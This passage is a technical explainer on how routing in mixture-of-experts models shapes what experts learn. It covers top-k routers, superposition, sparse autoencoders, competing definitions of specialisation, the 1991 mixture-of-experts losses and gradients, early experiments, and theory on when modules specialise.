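# How Selection and Gating Shape What Sub-Networks Learn

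## Gates, sub-networks and what specialisation means

Some neural networks contain sub-networks, parts with their own weights that the full network can use or leave out. A gate picks which sub-networks process a given input and sets how much each contributes. The best-known design of this kind is the mixture of experts (MoE), which dates from 1991 and now underlies many of the largest language models. In an MoE, the sub-networks are called experts, and engineers usually call the gate a router. During training, the gate's choices also determine which experts learn from which inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this turns the experts into specialists, in large part because they use the word "specialisation" for three different things.

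### One token through one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the current token is "apple", in a sentence about cooking. At a middle layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, the hidden state $x$, which also reflects the preceding words. An ordinary ("dense") transformer, the standard architecture for language models, would pass $x$ through one feed-forward network that has the same weights for every token. An MoE layer has $N$ such networks and runs only $k$ of them on $x$.

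The router is typically just a matrix $W$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert:

$$z = Wx$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k routing), turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ for the output of expert $i$:

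$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} e^{z_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Take four experts, $k = 2$, and a hidden state of only two numbers, $x = (1, 2)$. Let the rows of $W$ be $(1, 0.5)$, $(0, 0.5)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. The scores come out as 2, 1, −1 and 0, so experts 1 and 2 run and the other two do not. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs $(3, -1)$ and expert 2 outputs $(-1, 4)$, the layer's output is

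$$y = 0.73\,(3, -1) + 0.27\,(-1, 4) \approx (1.92,\ 0.34)$$

The model adds this to the hidden state it started from and hands the sum, $(2.92, 2.34)$, to the next layer. (Real models also rescale $x$ before the router reads it, which the example leaves out.)

Experts 3 and 4 did not run, and they learn nothing from this example. Their outputs do not appear in $y$, so a small change to their weights would not change the model's error on this token. Training does adjust the router, because its scores set the weights $g_i$.

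In one variant, used in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), the router computes weights over all the experts and then drops the experts it doesn't select, so the remaining weights sum to less than one. Other designs let each expert pick its tokens. This guarantees that the experts are used evenly, but it requires a batch of tokens to pick from, so it works poorly for a model that writes one token at a time. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason top-k routing has remained in use in language models.

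*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the same design at full scale. Each MoE layer in its V4-Pro model has 384 routed experts, of which 6 run per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (about 3%) are active for any one token. Companies build such models mainly because the computation per token depends on the active parameters, while the total can grow much larger. In V4-Pro's first three MoE layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so the choice is not learned.

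Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and runs 16 of 896 routed experts per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Its router differs slightly from the equations above. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the layer passes each expert's score through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ranks the experts by the result plus a correction specific to each expert. The correction affects only which experts the layer picks, because the weights come from the uncorrected sigmoid values.

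### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

An expert is itself a small network with internal units. In the common design that Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, analyse, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where Swish is a smooth on-off function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (The matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ sits inside the expert and has nothing to do with the router.) The entries of $h$ are the expert's neurons. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature, that is, one property of the input that the network represents: "this is French", say, or "a bracket is open". Mostly it doesn't work like that.

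The standard explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022 on small artificial networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two false readings. When the first and second are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works better for features that rarely occur together than for those that often do. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that overlap only slightly.

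This leads to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A neuron is one axis of the space. In the two-dimensional example, the first feature has a value of 1 on the horizontal axis and the other two each have −0.5, while the three values on the vertical axis are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Neither axis represents a single feature, whereas a monosemantic neuron would respond to only one. Checking what activates each of an expert's neurons can therefore give a confused picture of what the expert has learned, even when its features are orderly.

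A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the features behind the mixture. It is a separate model, trained after the fact, that rewrites a hidden state as a few active entries from a long list and then rebuilds the hidden state from them. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use,

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{pre}}$$

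where the vectors $b$ are learned offsets and TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a small and fully open MoE model, Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 entries, of which 32 may be active for any token. The hope is that each entry corresponds to one feature, which a person or another language model can then name by looking at the passages where it is most active.

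That hope isn't always met. The entries are whatever rebuilds the hidden state well under a limit on active entries, and nothing guarantees that the network computes with the same units. Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Several groups have found them good for generating hypotheses about a model, while others found that they weren't the best choice for detecting a concept known in advance. Results also depend on how well the SAE rebuilds its input. Of the five layers Lasy and colleagues tested in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open MoE model, layer 16 had the worst reconstruction and was the only one where plain neurons predicted the router's choices better than SAE entries did.

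### Three meanings of specialisation

Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both studied OLMoE-1B-7B in the same year, but reached different conclusions. Herbst and colleagues see the experts as fine-grained task specialists, each with a describable job such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues see a typical expert as serving a bundle of unrelated fine-grained features. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that routing follows from which hidden states resemble one another, and that the resulting patterns often resist human interpretation. Some of this is real disagreement, but the first two groups also measured different properties. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where its output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues used the features that best predict when the router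 selects it. An expert can be specialised in one of these respects without being specialised in the other.

*Routing specialisation* is how far the inputs sent to an expert differ from the average input. It is the easiest to measure, since it only takes counting: if 10% of all tokens in a layer come from code and 40% of an expert's tokens do, code is four times over-represented there. The base rate is essential, because any expert will process a lot of commas and "the" simply by virtue of reading English. To get a single number, Herbst and colleagues sort tokens into categories and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's mix $P$ and the layer's mix $Q$,

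$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where KL is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2 the result runs from 0 (same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The code-heavy expert just described, with "code" and "everything else" as the only categories, scores about 0.09, so small-looking values can hide a strong preference. Chance matters too. An expert that receives few tokens will drift from the base rate by luck, and Herbst and colleagues therefore compare each expert with a simulated one that draws the same number of tokens at random.

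*Functional specialisation* is the degree to which an expert's computation matters for some inputs and not for others. A selected expert may output something close to zero, so selection alone does not establish specialisation. The direct test is to switch the expert off and measure how much the model's error rises on different kinds of text, such as code, law and recipes. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3 used a version of this test on their own model, and took high sensitivity to the loss of the top experts as a sign of low redundancy. Two near-identical experts can compensate for each other's loss, however, so removing only one of them shows nothing. Herbst and colleagues instead use a technique called Logit Lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into scores for the next token. This shows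 which words the expert makes more likely, but not whether the model needs the expert, and the readings are noisy in early layers.

*Representational specialisation* is how much the features encoded in one expert differ from those in other experts. Researchers usually measure this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the neurons' activity. In k-sparse probing, the classifier may use only a small number $k$ of neurons, chosen because their average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept. If one neuron is enough, the expert has something close to a dedicated unit for that concept. If accuracy rises only when the probe can use 16 or 32 neurons, the concept is spread across several neurons. Herbst and colleagues ran such probes for 58 concepts, mainly to compare MoE models with dense ones, but running the same probe on every expert in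 a layer would show which experts encode the concept.

Herbst and colleagues probe each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. This suits their purpose, but it gives each expert a different test set, so a gap between two experts' scores may come from the routing rather than the features. Feeding all experts the same tokens would remove that problem, but most of them would then be processing inputs unlike those they trained on. A probe also shows only that information is available in the neurons, and the rest of the model may not use it.

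A hypothetical layer shows how the measures can give different results. Code makes up 10% of its input. The probe uses a single neuron to detect "inside an open bracket" and is scored from 0 to 1.

| Expert | Code among its tokens | Rise in error on code if removed | Rise in error on other text if removed | Probe score in this expert | Average probe score in the other experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
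| A | 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 10% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Expert A has routing specialisation only. The router sends it code, but its output matters no more on code than on other text, perhaps because another expert has learned the same thing. Anyone who looked only at token counts would call it the code expert. Expert B receives an average mix of tokens and encodes open brackets no better than its neighbours. The model still depends on it for code, though for almost nothing else, because its output weights turn that common information into a prediction that no other expert makes. Expert C has a clean neuron for open brackets, but the model makes no particular use of that neuron.

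Real models are unlikely to be so tidy, but there is evidence that the gap between routing and contribution exists in practice. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every expert neuron in six MoE models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, on nine groups of text that included code, mathematics and medicine, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, against 15–24% for samples from different groups and about 6% by chance. The neurons sat in experts that serve several domains at once, so neurons can specialise in a domain even when the expert containing them does not.

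Experts that held more than their share of a domain's neurons tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with typical correlations between 0.37 and 0.67. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, which counts a neuron only on tokens where the router ran its expert. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the correlations stayed positive in all six models but fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

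## How competition for training examples makes sub-networks differ

The experts in an MoE layer usually have the same design and start from random weights, so any lasting difference between them has to come from training. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) gave the original account of how this difference arises. When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes for one subtask disturb what the network has learned for the others, which slows learning and hurts performance on new data. Separate networks would avoid this problem. Hampshire and Waibel described such a system in 1989, but they decided beforehand which training cases belonged to which subtask. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the division to come out of training, and they argued that whether it does depends on the error function, or loss.

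### Three error functions

In the 1991 design, every expert runs on every case. The gate turns its scores $z_i$ into weights $g_i$ with the same exponential formula (the softmax) as a modern router, but over all the experts instead of a selected few. Let $o_i$ be the output of expert $i$, $d$ the desired output and $y = \sum_i g_i o_i$ the blend. The obvious loss is the squared error of the blend, which the earlier systems used:

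$$L_{\text{blend}} = \Big\lVert d - \sum_i g_i\,o_i \Big\rVert^2$$

One alternative treats the gate's weights as probabilities of picking a single expert, and takes the squared error to expect from that pick. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer by itself:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i g_i\,\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

Jacobs and colleagues got their best results with another loss, the mixture likelihood. It assumes that one expert generated the target, with the gate's weights as the odds for each expert, and that the target equals that expert's output plus Gaussian noise. The loss is the negative log of the probability that such a process would produce $d$ (leaving out constants):

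$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2}$$

The blended and weighted-sum losses are closer relatives than they look. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a lecture course, expand the squared error of a plain average of models, and the same algebra with gate weights gives

$$L_{\text{sum}} = L_{\text{blend}} + \sum_i g_i\,\lVert o_i - y \rVert^2$$

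The extra term is the spread of the experts' outputs around the blend. Under the blended loss, the experts' outputs can differ widely without penalty, provided their errors cancel. The weighted sum penalizes the spread, and the gate can reduce that penalty to zero by putting all its weight on one expert.

### What each loss does to the experts and the gate

Training moves every quantity against its gradient. For the experts, differentiating the first two losses gives

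$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{blend}}}{\partial o_i} = -2 g_i\,(d - y), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{sum}}}{\partial o_i} = -2 g_i\,(d - o_i)$$

The blended loss contains only the common error $d - y$, so apart from the gate weight all experts get the same correction. In the weighted sum, each expert gets its own error. For the mixture likelihood, the derivative of the logarithm puts the whole sum in the denominator:

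$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{mix}}}{\partial o_i} = -r_i\,(d - o_i), \qquad r_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_j \rVert^2}}$$

The fraction $r_i$ is the probability of expert $i$ given the target, computed by Bayes' rule with the gate's weight as the prior. An expert therefore learns from a case in proportion to how well it explains that case compared with the other experts.

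For the gate, the softmax adds one fact: a small rise in $z_i$ raises $g_i$ at the rate $g_i(1 - g_i)$ and lowers every other weight $g_j$ at the rate $g_i g_j$. Putting this into the three losses gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{blend}}}{\partial z_i} = -2 g_i\,(d - y)\cdot(o_i - y), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{sum}}}{\partial z_i} = g_i\big(\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2 - L_{\text{sum}}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{mix}}}{\partial z_i} = g_i - r_i$$

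When training minimizes the weighted sum of the experts' errors, the gate's score rises for any expert whose error is below the weighted average. When training maximizes the mixture likelihood instead, Jacobs and Jordan derive in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that the weights the gate assigns before seeing the target move towards the experts' probabilities given the target.

For example, suppose the target is 2.5 and two experts output 2 and −3, each with a gate weight of 0.5. The blend is −0.5, which is 3 too low. The table lists the push (the negative gradient) on each quantity.

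| Loss | Expert 1 (output 2) | Expert 2 (output −3) | Gate score of expert 1 | Gate score of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | +3 | +3 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| Weighted sum | +0.5 | +5.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| Mixture likelihood | +0.5 | +0.0000017 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The blended loss pushes both experts up equally, although expert 1 is only 0.5 away from the target. If the gate stayed fixed, training would end with the experts at 5 and 0. Their average would match the target, but expert 1 would be off by 2.5. In *Mixtures of Experts*, his notes for an earlier course, Hinton illustrates the same effect with a drawing in which the average of the other models lies on the far side of the target, so training drives a good model away from the correct answer. The direction of the push also depends on the other expert's output. If expert 2 had output 5 instead of −3, the blend would be 3.5, and the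 loss would push expert 1, still at 2, down. Jacobs and colleagues call this a strong coupling between experts, which makes them cooperate and typically leads to solutions that use many experts for each case.

Under the blended loss, the gate favours expert 1 only because expert 1's output is on the same side of the blend as the target. With a third expert at 10 and equal weights, the blend would be 3, slightly too high, and the gate's score for the expert at −3 would rise six times as much as its score for the expert at 2.

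The weighted sum removes the coupling, since no other expert can change the sign of an expert's own error. But it pushes expert 2 eleven times as hard as expert 1, so the expert that is worse at this case learns the most from it. The imbalance shrinks as the gate shifts weight to expert 1, because each push is proportional to the expert's gate weight, but expert 1 gets the larger push only once its weight passes 0.92. Jacobs and colleagues report that this loss works in practice and tends to assign each case to one expert. They object to how it behaves early in training, when the gate still weights the experts almost equally.

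Under the mixture likelihood, the probability that expert 2 produced the target is about 3 in 10 million. Expert 1 therefore does practically all the learning, and the gate moves towards it. Expert 2 barely changes, so it keeps whatever it is good at.

The competition is sometimes less one-sided. With equal gate weights, the push on an expert that misses by $m$ is proportional to $m\,e^{-m^2/2}$, which is largest at $m = 1$. Among experts that miss by more than 1, the closest one learns fastest, which is the situation Jacobs and colleagues describe. But if two experts miss by 0.1 and 1, they get pushes of 0.06 and 0.38, so the worse one learns more. Whether a miss counts as near depends on the assumed width of the noise, which is 1 here. With a width of 0.25, which Nowlan and Hinton used in a later experiment, the second expert's share of the credit would fall from 38% to less than 0.1%.

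Suppose we add a second, equally common kind of case with a target of −3.5, and nothing in the gate's input distinguishes the two kinds. With the gate stuck at equal weights, the weighted sum would draw both experts to −0.5, halfway between the targets. The mixture likelihood would still separate them, one settling near 2.5 and the other near −3.5, because it uses the target to assign credit. But the gate could not tell which expert to use on a new case. When the gate's input does distinguish the two kinds, each group that forms contains cases that one expert can model well. Hinton stresses that the cases in a group share a relationship between input and output, and need not have similar inputs.

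Training is not guaranteed to find the best grouping. An expert that is slightly ahead on some cases learns more from them and gets further ahead, so small early differences can determine the final grouping. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that early mixtures often used expectation-maximisation (EM) instead of plain gradient descent. EM alternates between computing the credits $r_i$ and refitting the model to them. In *Learning in Gated Neural Networks* (2019), Makkuva, Kannan and colleagues note that both methods get stuck in local optima, solutions that no small change improves. They designed one loss for recovering the experts' parameters and another for the gate's, and showed that gradient descent on these losses can learn both accurately.

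### Early tests

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture likelihood on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. They represented each recording by two numbers, the first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. On a plot of these numbers, the vowels form two pairs, and the vowels within each pair overlap a lot. Each expert could separate vowels only with a single straight line through the plot. Jacobs and colleagues compared mixtures of 4 and 8 such experts with ordinary networks that had one layer of 6 or 12 hidden units and roughly as many parameters. They trained each system on 50 speakers until its average squared error reached 0.08, tested it on the other 25, and repeated this 25 times.

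| System | Correct, training speakers | Correct, new speakers | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned about twice as fast but were no more accurate. Jacobs and colleagues attributed the identical scores to the data, in which small shifts in the boundaries don't change which examples a system gets wrong.

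The gate started with equal weights, so each expert received errors from all four vowels, and all the experts' lines moved towards the best single line for the whole dataset. Then one or more experts happened to receive somewhat more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and the lines moved apart. In the run that the paper plots, one expert separated the first pair, two others divided the second pair's slightly curved boundary between them, and the rest dropped out. In every simulation, all but two or three experts finished with gate weights of practically zero on all cases, so at least five of the eight experts in the larger mixture were effectively unused. This was an early form of the collapse that load-balancing losses now counteract.

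Jacobs and Jordan used the same loss on two vision tasks that Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn had devised in 1989. One of nine objects appears at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and the system has to report either what the object is or where it is. The system had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. Each expert received the image and a signal for the current task, while the gate received only the task signal. One expert could have learned both tasks, or the two larger ones could have learned one each. In all the simulations (the paper doesn't give their number), one of the larger experts learned "what" and the expert without hidden units learned "where", a task that doesn't need them.

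This is weaker evidence for a discovered division of labour than it may seem. The gate's input had only two values, "what" and "where", so the only division it could make was the one the designers had in mind. The competition determined whether the tasks were divided at all, and which expert got which. Jacobs followed up on how experts are matched to tasks in *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture*. Networks that received input through small, separate patches of the image tended to win tasks about categories, such as whether one thing is above another, while those with large, overlapping patches tended to win tasks about exact distances or particular shapes.

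The second experiment in Jacobs and Jordan's paper comes closer to discovery because the gate's input did not show which loads were alike. Six experts learned to move a simulated two-joint robot arm along a path while it carried different loads. The gate received each load's identity, such as payload A or payload B, but not its mass. The experts still divided the loads into mass categories such as light, medium and heavy, and the mixture learned faster than a single network. Heavy loads went to the same expert because they require similar control of the arm, which is Hinton's point about shared relationships between input and output.

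### The gate's input and the resulting division

Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, showed that performance depends heavily on what the gate receives. They used 1,494 recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers (32 men, 28 women and 15 children). In one condition, both the gate and the experts received the two formants. In the other four, the experts received the formants and the gate received only information about the speaker: an arbitrary identity label, the category (man, woman or child), the range of the speaker's formants, or both the category and the range. For comparison, an ordinary network received the same total information. The table gives the percentage of vowels each system got wrong.

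| Information besides the formants | Mixture, training data | Ordinary network, training data | Mixture, new speakers | Ordinary network, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.8 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| Speaker identity | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Man, woman or child | 13.0 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| Formant range | 11.6 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Category and range | 5.6 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 16.1 |

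The mixtures did better in every comparison, but some of the comparisons were uneven. For the condition with both cues, Nowlan and Hinton first trained three experts while the gate received only the category, then copied them and let the copies specialise further once the gate also received the range. They found this staged training hard to reproduce in a single network. Some mixtures also started with many more parameters (almost 3,600 against about 1,200 in the formant-range condition), although many experts later dropped out. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, built staged division into the architecture itself, so that competing networks split the inputs into regions and then split those regions again.

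The finding about how the experts divided the data doesn't depend on these comparisons. When the gate received only formants, the mixture grouped the recordings by tongue position, and a single expert handled the four front vowels in every simulation. The mixture grouped the recordings by type of speaker when the gate received speaker identities instead, although the identity labels didn't indicate who was a man, a woman or a child. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and none of the children, another handled 87% of the children and none of the men, and the women were spread over several experts. The vowels and the loss were the same in both conditions, so the same data could be divided in at least two quite different ways, and the gate's input largely determined which one the experts learned.

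### From the mixture likelihood to the top-k mask

Modern MoE layers have gone back to blending the experts' outputs. *EMO* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which is to minimise the full model's next-token prediction error plus some side terms. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) gives the same objective and notes that the load-balancing term encourages variety in the choice of experts without specifying how that variety should be organised. No term in this objective compares an individual expert's output with a target.

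It would be hard to add one, because a layer in the middle of a language model has no target vector $d$. It receives only an error signal from the layers above, which indicates how the combined output should change. Finding out how well each expert would have done by itself would require running the rest of the model once per expert.

What keeps the experts apart instead is the hard choice of which ones to run. Write $m_i = 1$ for a selected expert and $m_i = 0$ for the others, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the layer's output. Then

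$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = m_i\,g_i\,\delta$$

*Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (2025) points out that training treats the mask $m$ as a constant when computing these gradients. The mask is an all-or-nothing version of the 1991 $r_i$, which also kept a case from changing the experts it didn't belong to.

The credit $r_i$, however, depends on how well each expert matched the target, while the router sets the mask beforehand, from the hidden state alone. Suppose that only one of the earlier experts, at 2 and −3, runs with a weight of 1, and the target is again 2.5. If the router picks expert 1, that expert gets a push of +1 and expert 2 gets none, much as under the mixture likelihood. If it picks expert 2, that expert gets a push of +11, and expert 1, which was already close to the target, gets none. The mask guarantees that the two experts learn from different cases, but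 whether each case goes to the expert that suits it depends on the training of the router, whose gradients also come from the blended loss.

When $k$ is greater than 1, the selected experts share an error signal, which Jacobs and colleagues wanted to avoid. If both experts run, they get the same +3. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves a version of this for real expert networks. Two experts that run on the same token share $\delta$, so the cosine similarity between the gradients for their output matrices $W_{\text{down}}$ equals the cosine similarity between their internal activations $h$. Two experts that start as copies and always run together therefore get updates in the same direction, and the shared error signal does nothing to make them differ.

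*GaP-MoE* (2026) treats this overlap as an obstacle to specialisation and alters the gradients directly. For each token, one selected expert is the leader and keeps its gradient unchanged. The others lose the part of their gradient that lies along the directions in which the leader has recently been learning.

Theory also suggests that running fewer experts at once makes it easier to tell them apart. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, study how accurately one can recover the individual experts from data that a mixture has generated. They assume the mixture likelihood, so their results don't carry over directly to the blended loss. If two experts give similar predictions wherever both are active, changes in one can partly cancel changes in the other, and the data then reveal little about either. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between any two experts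 and $n$ the number of observations. With all $N$ experts active, their bound on the error grows as

$$\Delta^{-(2N-2)}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

When only $k \geq 2$ experts are active, $k$ replaces $N$ in the exponent. For a distance of 0.1 and four experts, the factor that depends on $\Delta$ is a million when all four are active and a hundred when two are. When one expert is active, the factor disappears because there is nothing to disentangle.

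These are upper bounds, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether they are the best possible. The figures for sparse routing also cover only what each expert does on inputs that activate it, because its behaviour on other inputs does not affect the data.

### The specialisation argument

Together, these pieces form a general argument that selecting among sub-networks during training turns them into specialists. The argument has six premises. The first five lead to the conclusion that the sub-networks will come to compute different things, and the sixth adds that a person could name the difference.

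1. The data have parts that need different computations. In the four-vowel test, the best line for separating one pair of vowels was a poor line for the other pair.
2. The gate can tell the parts apart. Its input has to contain something that indicates which part a case belongs to, as the payload labels did for the robot arm.
3. The learning signal goes mainly to the selected sub-network. The credit $r_i$ brought this about in 1991, and in current language models the top-k mask does.
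4. Serving several parts costs a sub-network accuracy. A vowel expert with a single straight line had to do worse on one pair in order to do well on the other.
5. Nothing else in training forces the parts to mix. No other term in the loss, and no rule about how many inputs each sub-network must receive, sends cases from different parts to the same place.
6. The parts match human categories. The experts' territories then follow lines that people already draw, such as men, women and children among speakers, or code, law and biology among texts.

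## What theory says the data must be like for modules to specialise

The first two premises of the specialisation argument are conditions on the data. Several groups have studied how strict these conditions are by analysing networks and datasets simple enough to solve on paper.

### Features that identify a single example

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, ask when a module learns a rule that carries over to new cases rather than memorising answers. The designer chooses each module's inputs and outputs, with no gate, so the results concern what a module learns from its data, however those data reach it.

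In the main example, an agent has to find one of eight objects. Three bits, each +1 or −1, describe the object's size, shape and colour. These are compositional features, because each value recurs across several objects. The network also receives the object's position through a separate set of inputs, one per object, each of which is on only for its own object. Likewise, some outputs are left or right turns that follow from the three bits, and the others are memorised actions, one per object. In the general version there are $n$ bits and $2^n$ examples, and each example has $k$ identifying inputs of strength $r$.

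The network could fit the training data equally well by computing the turns from the bits, from the identifying inputs, or from any mixture of the two. Only the bits help with a new object, since its identifying input was never on during training.

The number of examples needed depends on which of these the network uses. Every object has its own identifying input, so the eight examples are linearly independent and the whole task has rank 8. A network therefore has to train on all eight. The bits alone have rank 3, so three independent examples are enough to determine how the turns depend on the bits.

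Three examples drawn at random are often enough. A set of three fails only if it contains two opposite patterns, such as $(1, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1, 1)$. The eight patterns form four opposite pairs, so a successful set has one pattern from each of three pairs. There are $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ such sets out of a possible 56 (57%). A set of four fails only if it consists of two complete pairs. Only 6 of the 70 possible sets do, so 64 (91%) succeed. Five examples are always enough. Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it picks out the low-rank part and learns it separately from the rest.

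To see whether training finds this solution, they use a deep linear network, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, which has two layers of weights and no on-off function between them. Training on such a network splits into independent modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation between the two patterns (a singular value of the data) and $\delta$ the variance of the input pattern. Starting from a small strength $\pi_0$, the mode grows as

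$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right) e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve that ends at $\lambda/\delta$ and gets halfway there at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2\lambda} \ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0} - 1\right)$$

The network therefore learns strongly correlated patterns first. Suppose all three bits matter for the output and each object has one identifying input and one memorised action, with $r = 1$. The three modes that involve the bits have $\lambda = 9/8$ and the other five have $\lambda = 1/8$, so the network learns the bits nine times as fast as the other modes.

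The bit modes also contain the identifying inputs. If object 3 is red, its identifying input is evidence for red, so training puts some weight on it. After training on all eight objects, the network takes $8/9$ of each turn from the relevant bit and $1/9$ from the identifying input. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never becomes fully systematic on any dataset in their family, because the same mode always carries both kinds of feature.

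That result is all-or-nothing, and the shortfall can be tiny. The identifying inputs' share is $k r^2 / (2^n + k r^2)$, or one part in 1,025 for ten bits with $k = r = 1$.

Identifying inputs matter more when training examples are scarce. A linear module that receives only the bits and trains on $(1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 1, -1)$ and $(1, -1, 1)$ gets $(1, -1, -1)$ exactly right, because the new pattern equals the second example plus the third minus the first. When the module also receives identifying inputs of strength 2, the value in several of the paper's simulations, it spreads its weights over both kinds of input and outputs $(0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$ for the new pattern. The signs are correct, but each value is a fifth of the size it should be.

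Giving the turns and the memorised actions separate modules doesn't fix this, because the module for the turns still receives the identifying inputs. In the theory, the problem goes away only if the inputs are separated too, so that one module connects the bits to the turns and another connects the identifying inputs to the memorised actions.

Jarvis and colleagues then trained convolutional networks, which are not linear, on images of three handwritten digits side by side. One set of 30 outputs named each digit separately, and another set of 1,000 named the whole number. They compared an undivided network with one whose filters they had split between the two sets of outputs. Only the split network's separate-digit outputs generalised well. Both halves of that network received the whole image, so separating the outputs was enough here, which is a weaker requirement than the linear theory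 would suggest.

An MoE layer's router separates examples, while the theorem requires separating the features within each example. Every expert receives the full hidden state, including anything that identifies the current passage. Routing can still change which features occur together in an expert's examples, and this may help or hurt. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect red. If most red things in its training images are cars, it will learn to detect car features and will do badly when the task is to find a red ball.

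### Why shared pathways learn faster

Identifying features are one obstacle to specialisation. Another arises when different parts of the data need the same computation. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, study this in gated deep linear networks, which are linear except that gates switch groups of neurons and connections on or off for each example. The activity of layer $v$ is

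$$h_v = g_v \sum_{q} g_q W_q h_{s(q)}$$

where the sum runs over the connections $q$ that lead into the layer, $s(q)$ is the layer that $q$ comes from, and the $g$'s are the gates. The gates make the network as a whole non-linear, so it can solve tasks that no linear network can. But training does not set them. They are part of the dataset, fixed in advance for every example.

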